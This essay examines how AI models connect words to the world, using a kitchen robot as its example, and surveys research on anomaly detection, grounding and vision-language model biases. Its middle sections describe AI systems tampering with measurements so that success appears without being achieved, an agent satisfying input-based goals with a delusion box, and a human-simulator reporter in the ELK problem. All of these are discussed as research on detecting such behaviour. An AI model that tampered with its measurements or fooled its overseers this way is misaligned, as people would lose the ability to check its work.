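The results about capable agents hold for almost all environments that have a single decision and a single reward, and in which the best choice depends on the conditions. They also require that the answer affects nothing except the reward, which excludes cases where the answer leads the engineer to move the cup. Throughout, the agent is assumed never to be wrong about what it observes and to share all its variables with the developers, so "cup" is already in both models and the problem of finding it doesn't arise.

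### The usual cause of two signals

The Alignment Research Center's own approach is to look inside the model for the usual reason behind a pattern in the readings. *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates this with the grid of cells that McCarthy used to defend the correspondence theory of truth. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Scientists who don't know the rules observe the grid through two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. A glider that passes A therefore reaches B after 100 steps.

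Suppose sensors A and B each fire on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, A would fire and B would follow 100 steps later about 0.0001% of the time. The scientists observe this "A-B pattern" on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They train a model to predict the readings, then look inside it for an explanation of the pattern. The model fills a grid at random and simulates it. A rough explanation is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear, nothing gets in their way, and the glider passes both sensors.

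To check a new A-B pattern, the scientists see whether these steps happened in the model's simulation. If they did, a glider caused the pattern; if not, something else produced the same readings. The scientists might also find explanations that include a rare second cause, such as an "acorn", a small pattern that grows and might set off both sensors. ARC therefore proposes looking for any explanation that covers at least, say, 99.9% of the correlation in training but not the new case. If there is one, something other than a glider may have caused the new case.

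This method can flag too much. A "glider gun" is a pattern that keeps producing gliders. If guns never occurred in training, the method might reject their gliders, because it treats the way a glider formed as part of the explanation. ARC hopes to avoid this by looking for the latest common cause of both signals, which would be the glider and not whatever produced it. Dretske answered the distality problem in a similar way, using several routes from an object to a state to pick out the object. A more serious risk is that the method could flag everything, because every new case has some feature that was rare in training, and someone could always restrict the explanation to cases without that feature. ARC suggests ways to exclude such restrictions but isn't sure that the approach will work.

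ARC also thinks that a strawberry a robot picks in a field should count, because its colour, seeds and flavour occur together for the usual reason. It thinks a laboratory imitation shouldn't count, and neither should an exact atomic copy, because a copying machine would explain why the copy's properties occur together. This reasoning is less convincing for cups, because an unusual cause is a good reason to check a sentence but doesn't make it false. If a machine made a perfect copy of cup-22 and put it on the table, there would be a cup on the table, and the robot could pour tea into it.

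### Tests on language models

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing whether a model's internal states reveal misleading measurements. The paper defines measurement tampering as a system making several measurements indicate success without achieving it. Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes don't. When every measurement indicates success, the example is a real positive if the result was achieved and a fake positive if it wasn't.

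One dataset adapts the guarded diamond, using short programs that may remove a "diamond" from a "vault", followed by three checks of the vault's contents. The untrusted training examples contain 40% real positives and 10% fake ones. The other datasets use stories about an AI with a profit target and an auditor, texts revised according to a list of conditions, and program functions that could pass their tests despite being incorrect.

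The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to separate real from fake positives without using the true labels. One technique starts with cases where the measurements disagree, as when the kitchen camera detects a cup and the pad reads zero. Some of these cases may involve tampering that only partly succeeded. The researchers train a small classifier to recognize which of the model's internal states go with such disagreement, then apply it to cases where all the measurements agree.

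This technique did best on the stories and clearly beat the simple baselines on the revised texts, though it was far from perfect on both. Four techniques beat the baselines on the diamond programs, but none made a significant difference on the program functions, where the model could barely predict the test results to begin with. Roger and colleagues constructed the misleading cases themselves instead of training a system to tamper. For the stories, GPT-4 supplied the answers that counted as true, so success there meant agreeing with another model.

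Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later tested more general detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using models trained to make systematic mistakes in certain contexts. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produces in an unusual way, without requiring a full explanation of how the model works. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but probably need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are higher.

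Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a single mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that current methods identify which features are active in a network, but not which mechanisms are. An adversary can also disguise a network's internal states. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites this as a reason to use influence functions instead of analysing those states. Influence functions estimate how much individual training examples contribute to an output.

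### When the model's concepts change

A robot that has connected its goal to the cup in its model may later replace the model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent whose goals refer to states or objects in its ontology, the set of things its model can represent. If the agent adopts a new ontology, it must translate its goals before it can evaluate anything in the new one.

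The kitchen robot might start with a model in which every object is a cup or not a cup, and every cup is on the table or not. The engineer assigns a value of 1 to On(cup, table). Further training replaces this model with one that represents shapes, materials and positions. The robot now has to decide whether a bowl with a handle is a cup, and whether a cup on a tray is on the table. Several translations between the two models may agree about everything the robot has seen so far but disagree about these cases.

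De Blanc points out that goals about sensor inputs avoid this problem, because the set of possible inputs stays the same. But the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and its inputs are only a proxy for those effects. An agent with goals about its inputs can also satisfy them by using a delusion box to alter those inputs.

The announcement *ARC's first technical report* describes mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge. The forum post *core assumptions of elk* argues that the problem is unsolvable unless the predictor and people share some concepts, such as "diamond". Otherwise, there might be no natural difference, from a person's point of view, between a direct translator and a human simulator. "Unsolvable" may be too strong if a partial match is enough. Christiano and colleagues note that people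 could reject a plan after an honest "no" to the question about the diamond, even if they didn't understand how the tampering worked.

The kitchen robot could keep its old model for a while and ask the engineer whenever the two models disagree about a cup. She can settle the case of the bowl by looking at it and deciding what she wants. But if the new model implies that an object is a solid imitation, while the old model classifies it as a cup and she agrees, her answer could lead the robot to adopt the wrong translation.

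## What perception adds to trained models

The robot's new model might be a large language model, a network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Without a camera, it receives no readings from any kitchen, but it can still write sentences about cups, such as "the cup is on the table." In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn what words mean from text alone. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It can't see either island, but it learns to predict the messages so well that it cuts in and impersonates one of the people.

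In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, an octopus learns the patterns in messages that two people send over an undersea cable, then starts replying in place of one of them. It manages small talk. But when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has never come across a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller concluded that it never knew what the messages were about, because it had access only to their form.

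The bear example may be weaker evidence than it seems. An octopus that had read ten thousand survival manuals might give excellent advice, and Bender and Koller would then have to say that the advice means something only to the person fighting the bear.

One reply starts from how people refer to things they have never encountered. People today can refer to Aristotle because his name reached them through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that a language model's words can refer in a similar way, through their history in the community that wrote the text. They imagined Izzy, who has lived in a sensory-deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through a text screen. If Izzy types "I would like a cup of tea", his words are about cups and tea, even though he has never seen either. A critic can object that Izzy is a person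 who intends to use words as others do. Philosophers disagree about whether a model would need such an intention.

David Chalmers argued in 2023 that a lack of senses doesn't prove a system can't think, because a being that had never sensed anything might still think about numbers or its own thoughts. This is plausible for "7 is prime", but it doesn't explain how such a being could know where a particular cup is.

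Coelho Mollo and Millière, who argued that some text-trained networks can have content, also distinguished several things that people call grounding. These include a word's connection to what it is about, to perception and action, and to other words. They consider the first the central problem and argue that a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving it.

### Harnad's toddler

Stevan Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem, still held in 2025 that words get their meaning from the senses. In *Language writ large* he argues that language models completely lack people's capacity to connect words to things and combine the words into sentences that are true or false. He suggests that some of the models' apparent depth comes from constraints that appear in language at a very large scale. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, a published conversation with a chatbot,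 he calls language models ungrounded tools, like dictionaries, for a user whose own words are already grounded.

As his zebra example showed, Harnad doesn't require a separate experience for every word. He asks for the smallest set of words in a dictionary that can define all the rest. Take a tiny dictionary in which a mug is a large cup, a cup is a small container, a box is a square container, and a container is something like a cup or a box. These definitions are circular. But if a robot has learned to recognise containers, and knows words like "small" and "square", it can define "cup" and "box", and then "mug", so only one of the four words needs grounding.

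To pass Harnad's test for understanding, a system has to match people both in conversation and in dealing with the things its words refer to, with no time limit. He calls "hybrid" a weasel word for systems that fall short of this. He would accept a robot toddler that learned its categories from the bottom up and then received a dictionary, or even a language model. The kitchen robot in this section instead starts with the dictionary and gets a camera later.

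If Harnad is right, a text-only model's sentence "the cup is on the table" is true or false only under someone else's interpretation. This matters a good deal to a theory of meaning but less to an engineer, who interprets the sentence herself and wants to know what would change it if somebody took the cup away.

### Inherited corrections and live ones

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) grants for the sake of argument that a model's words can have content, but argues that this doesn't show that anything would correct the model if it were wrong. The octopus and Izzy support opposite verdicts about reference, but in both cases a fact can't affect what they write unless someone types it into the cable or onto the screen.

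Reynolds assesses what he calls an arrangement, which is a model together with the records, tools, sensors and human reviewers available for a particular task. An output is answerable to its subject to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect whether the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws the output. He then separates two sources of answerability:

- Derivative answerability comes from corrections that people made before training. If generations of cooks noticed that a recipe failed and rewrote it, a model that learned from their books inherits the improvement.
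- Live answerability requires a current route by which a new mismatch can reach the output. A text-only model has no such route to the kitchen table, so its answer stays the same when somebody moves the cup.

Learning from human text doesn't guarantee that a model inherits corrections made for accuracy. Propagandists revise their texts to make them more persuasive, and a model can inherit that too. Training against an automatic checker also doesn't give the model a way to check its later answers. If developers train a model on arithmetic with a checker and then remove the checker, the model keeps the skill but can't use the checker to catch new mistakes.

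A live route may still fail to correct anything. Reynolds reserves the term corrective control for arrangements that can detect and repair a new error, and he lists five conditions for it. Suppose somebody removes the cup while the robot's memory still contains On(cup, table):

1. The change has to reach the robot, for instance through the camera.
2. The robot has to register that the new reading conflicts with the sentence.
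3. The check must not simply repeat the original mistake, as a second look at the sugar jar with the same network would.
4. The conflict has to be specific enough to show what needs changing.
5. The robot has to make the change in time, and the change has to be an improvement.

All five conditions must hold along a single connected path. In one of his examples, a monitor correctly reports that a thermometer has drifted, but everybody ignores the alert. This meets the first four conditions but doesn't correct anything. A camera by itself helps mainly with the first condition.

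From this, Reynolds predicts that each addition to a language model will help with some tasks much more than others. Applied to the kitchen, his main predictions look like this:

| Addition | Should help with | Should help little with |
|---|---|---|
| Searching current records | whether the maker has recalled this cup | whether the cup is on the table |
| Comparing several answers from the same model | slips in reasoning | facts that none of the answers drew on |
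| Training on people's ratings | giving answers people like | facts the raters didn't check |
| A camera image | whether a cup is in view | how many grams it weighs |
| A measuring tool | how many grams it weighs | facts the tool doesn't measure |

He hasn't tested these predictions on real systems. In one proposed experiment, a medical model would get either a search tool or a measuring tool. Searching should help mostly with questions covered by a guideline, and measuring mostly with questions about a particular patient. If searching helped equally with both, that would count against his prediction. In a second experiment, researchers would compare two checkers with the same accuracy and the same information. One would come from the same family of models as the system it checks, and the other would be trained separately. The checker that shares fewer of the system's mistakes should correct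 more of them.

Reynolds acknowledges that a simpler theory also predicts the first result, since a model should do better when it gets the information a question requires. His own account has to predict new combinations of tools and tasks better than the simpler theory does, or help engineers choose what to add. So far he has run the proposed analysis only on simulated data, to see whether it could detect a difference he had built in. The table depends on these experiments, but his distinction between content and correction doesn't.

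### Concepts learned with and without pictures

Another kind of experiment tests whether pictures change what a model learns. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains the reasoning behind such comparisons. If the concepts of a text-only model and a model with perception don't measurably differ, there is little reason to think perception matters for the question at hand. If they do differ, data from people can show which model's concepts are closer to people's.

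Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked models to rate about 4,442 words in the way people had, and compared their ratings with people's. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, write that the study included GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which learned from text only, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which also learned from images. Some ratings concerned the senses, such as how strongly one experiences a thing by touch or smell. Others concerned movement of the hands, mouth, legs and other parts of the body. A third group covered qualities such as pleasantness, size and how concrete a word is.

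They compared the ratings one dimension at a time and in groups of dimensions. The group comparison measured how similar each pair of words was in the human ratings and in the model's, then checked whether the same pairs were similar in both. With both methods, the models matched people best on the third group, less well on the senses and worst on movement. For example, a model may rate "cup" as a neutral word, as people do, but differ from them on how much a cup involves the hands.

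The models that had learned from images did better on vision-related ratings, particularly imageability (how easily a word calls up a mental picture) and concreteness. This is evidence that images help, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than their exposure to images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the images. The study also classed imageability and concreteness as ratings that don't directly concern the senses. A camera supplies only sight, whereas the largest gap was in movement.

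Models may be able to get some of the missing information without senses. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later finding that further training on some of the human ratings substantially improves a model's performance on such ratings. Reynolds would count this information as inherited, because it comes from people who touched and smelled things. The ratings don't measure whether a model can tell that a particular cup is on a particular table.

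### Five-legged dogs

A model with a camera can be tested on that more directly, by showing it something that contradicts what it learned in training. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image editors to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns. They then asked five leading models of the time neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

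All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy was 17.05% on the altered pictures, and 2.12% on the altered pictures of animals. About 76% of the answers to altered pictures matched what Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge, such as four legs for a dog. They report similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok-4.

Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, the parts of such models that turn a picture into numbers, and it got the leg count right 95.26% of the time. Information about the extra leg was therefore available at that stage, and something later in the model failed to use it. Removing the background from the pictures raised the models' average accuracy to 38.14%, which suggests that recognising a familiar scene triggers the familiar answer.

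Such errors can come from the rest of the picture as well as from memory of the world. In another test by the same researchers, the models saw a grid in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. When the models miscounted the marks in that cell, 56% of their wrong answers were the number that fit the pattern. The researchers had invented these grids, so the models got that number from the other cells rather than from memory.

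In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and easier counting. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears, and mostly used small numbers. People who saw each picture for a few seconds were right 98.9% of the time on ordinary pictures and 97.5% on altered ones. Average accuracy across 16 models fell from 91.6% to 49.5%. Of the models' answers to altered pictures, 39.1% gave the usual number and only 11.4% gave some other wrong number. If the models were just bad at counting, we would expect their mistakes to be more spread out.

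The models wrongly gave the usual number 64–67% of the time when the researchers had removed a leg or an ear, compared with 22–36% when they had added one. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models seem to get the usual number from recognising the parrot in the picture.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried four ways to make the models rely more on what was in front of them:

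| Change | Models tested | Gain in accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warn that some pictures are altered and ask for a count of what is visible | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Let the model reason before it answers | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increase the model's internal attention to the relevant parts | 14 | 3.3 points |

The last of these adds no information to the picture, so its success supports the earlier finding that the models had evidence they didn't use. But all four gains are small. The figure from the attention experiment is also an upper estimate, because the experiment used the best of 12 settings for each model.

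How much a model relies on expectation also depends on what the picture shows. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 15.1% of altered pictures and gave the expected answer in 84.5%. On altered industrial pictures, however, it was right 85.1% of the time. An engineer who tested her robot only on machine parts could greatly overestimate its accuracy.

### Answers without a picture

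Some models also answer questions about images they were never given. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions in 20 categories and put the questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions common in such evaluations, most did so 90–100% of the time. If the kitchen camera failed to send its image, a robot built on such a model might still report a cup.

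Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six widely used tests of visual understanding, with and without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without them. Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions right with the pictures and 60% without. It has kept three quarters of its accuracy, and the pictures account for only 20 points. (If each question has four options, pure guessing would account for 25.)

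In their most extreme case, they trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions must have given away many of the answers. Because of this fault, a high score on such a test can't establish that a model used the images, though the result doesn't show that the models given images ignored them.

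Comparing a model's answers with and without an image can help show whether it used the image, but the result can be ambiguous. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label answers and treats the label only as an indirect sign of what the model did with the image. A model may answer "four legs" without a picture because dogs usually have four, and give the same answer with a picture because it counted them. Altering the picture so that counting and remembering lead to different answers avoids this problem.

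### Whether it is a mistake to rely on memory

To get the most correct answers on ordinary photographs, a model should sometimes rely on its background knowledge over its vision. Suppose one dog in 100,000 has five legs, and a robot's vision system mistakes four legs for five, or five for four, 1% of the time. When a dog appears to have five legs, the chance that it really does is only about 0.1%, so the robot should answer "four".

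By the same reasoning, the robot should change its mind when it learns that the pictures are unusual. If one dog in ten had an extra leg, an apparently five-legged dog would really have five legs about 92% of the time. But when Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some pictures were altered, average accuracy rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%. People didn't need the warning. So sensible caution about rare events doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour.

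The newest models in *CounterCount* still had this problem. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was the most accurate of the 16 models on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Two smaller open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), did better on the altered pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning in these tests and tried reasoning only on two families of open models, so Sonnet 5 might do better when it can reason first.

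Models also show signs of rapid improvement. AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 83.6% for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro on the test that Vo and colleagues designed. This figure is second-hand. The pictures have also been public since 2025, so the model may have learned from them or from similar ones. If the score reflects a general skill, answering from memory is a fault of particular models, not something every model with a camera must do.

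### Grounding as a profile

A single score can hide such differences, and Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, propose replacing the question "is this system grounded?" with several measurements. One of their examples is a robot in a kitchen that hears "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl". Before measuring anything, the evaluator has to state four things: the situation, the kind of meaning at issue (here, which object the phrase picks out), the disturbances the robot should cope with, and the range of kitchens it should work in. She then examines five properties:

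- Authenticity. The links from words to meanings have to be inside the robot and not in the head of the person who evaluates it. In the stronger version, the robot must also have acquired them through its own learning.
- Preservation. "Red", "mug" and "bowl" each keep their intended meaning when the robot processes them.
- Faithfulness. The robot takes the whole command as the speaker intended. A second, separate requirement is that training shaped its internal states because they led to success at this kind of task.
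- Robustness. Dimmer light or a small slip in speech recognition changes the robot's interpretation only slightly.
- Compositionality. A robot that has learned "left of" and "behind" separately can handle "the red mug behind the bowl" without having heard that phrase.

The first part of faithfulness has a simple form. For a phrase s, the error is

d(A(Γ(Φ(s))), I(s)).

Φ turns the words into an internal state, Γ turns that state into concepts, and A relates the concepts to things in the scene. I(s) is the meaning the speaker intended, and d measures distance. For a robot with a camera, d can depend on how well two regions of the image overlap. If the region the robot picks out shares 60 square centimetres with the mug, and the two together cover 80, the error is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. If it picks out a different mug, the error is 1. Quigley and Maynard also add a penalty for getting a relation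 such as "left of" wrong.

They judge that language models match human meanings well and cope with small disturbances in tasks that involve only language. Without interaction with the world, these models lack a history in which their states led to success at tasks in it. They judge that human language meets all five requirements. The proposal is more a plan for measuring than a set of measurements, and somebody still has to supply I(s), much as McCarthy needed a designer who could look at the kitchen.

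The altered animals show why the measures have to be read together. A robot that says "four legs" for every dog would look perfectly robust, since no change in the light would ever affect its answer. The faithfulness measure would reveal its errors only if the evaluator had included dogs with three or five legs in the range of cases. Quigley and Maynard require the evaluator to state that range in advance, which is useful because the choice of range can decide the result.

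### Taking the cup away

For the engineer, a camera is most important because it lets the robot's output change when something on the table changes. This is Reynolds's live route, and text can't replace it because the text was finished before somebody moved the cup. Training on images has a different benefit. It may make the model more accurate about cups in general, as the ratings in Xu and colleagues' study suggest, but the model can't learn from those images where this cup is now.

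Giving a model a camera doesn't ensure that its answers depend on what the camera detects. Suppose the cup is on the table on 95% of mornings. A model that ignores its camera and always answers "yes" when asked if the cup is there is right 95% of the time. A model that relies entirely on a camera that is wrong 10% of the time is right 90% of the time. The first model scores higher on ordinary mornings, even though it still answers "yes" when the cup is gone.

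Even a good reasoner would override that camera. If the camera shows an empty table, there is still about a 68% chance that the cup is there. If the camera were wrong only 1% of the time, this would fall to about 16%, and the robot should then say "no". A model therefore uses its camera well if it weights the image according to the camera's reliability. We can't tell whether it does this from cases where the image matches what the model expected.

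The engineer can test whether the model's answer depends on the image by taking pairs of photographs that differ only in whether the cup is there, and counting how often the answer changes between them. She should include plenty of scenes where the cup is missing from its usual place, since the models in *CounterCount* overlooked missing parts most often. She should also include the sugar jar, because a model whose answer depends on the image can still mistake the jar for a cup and give a false answer.
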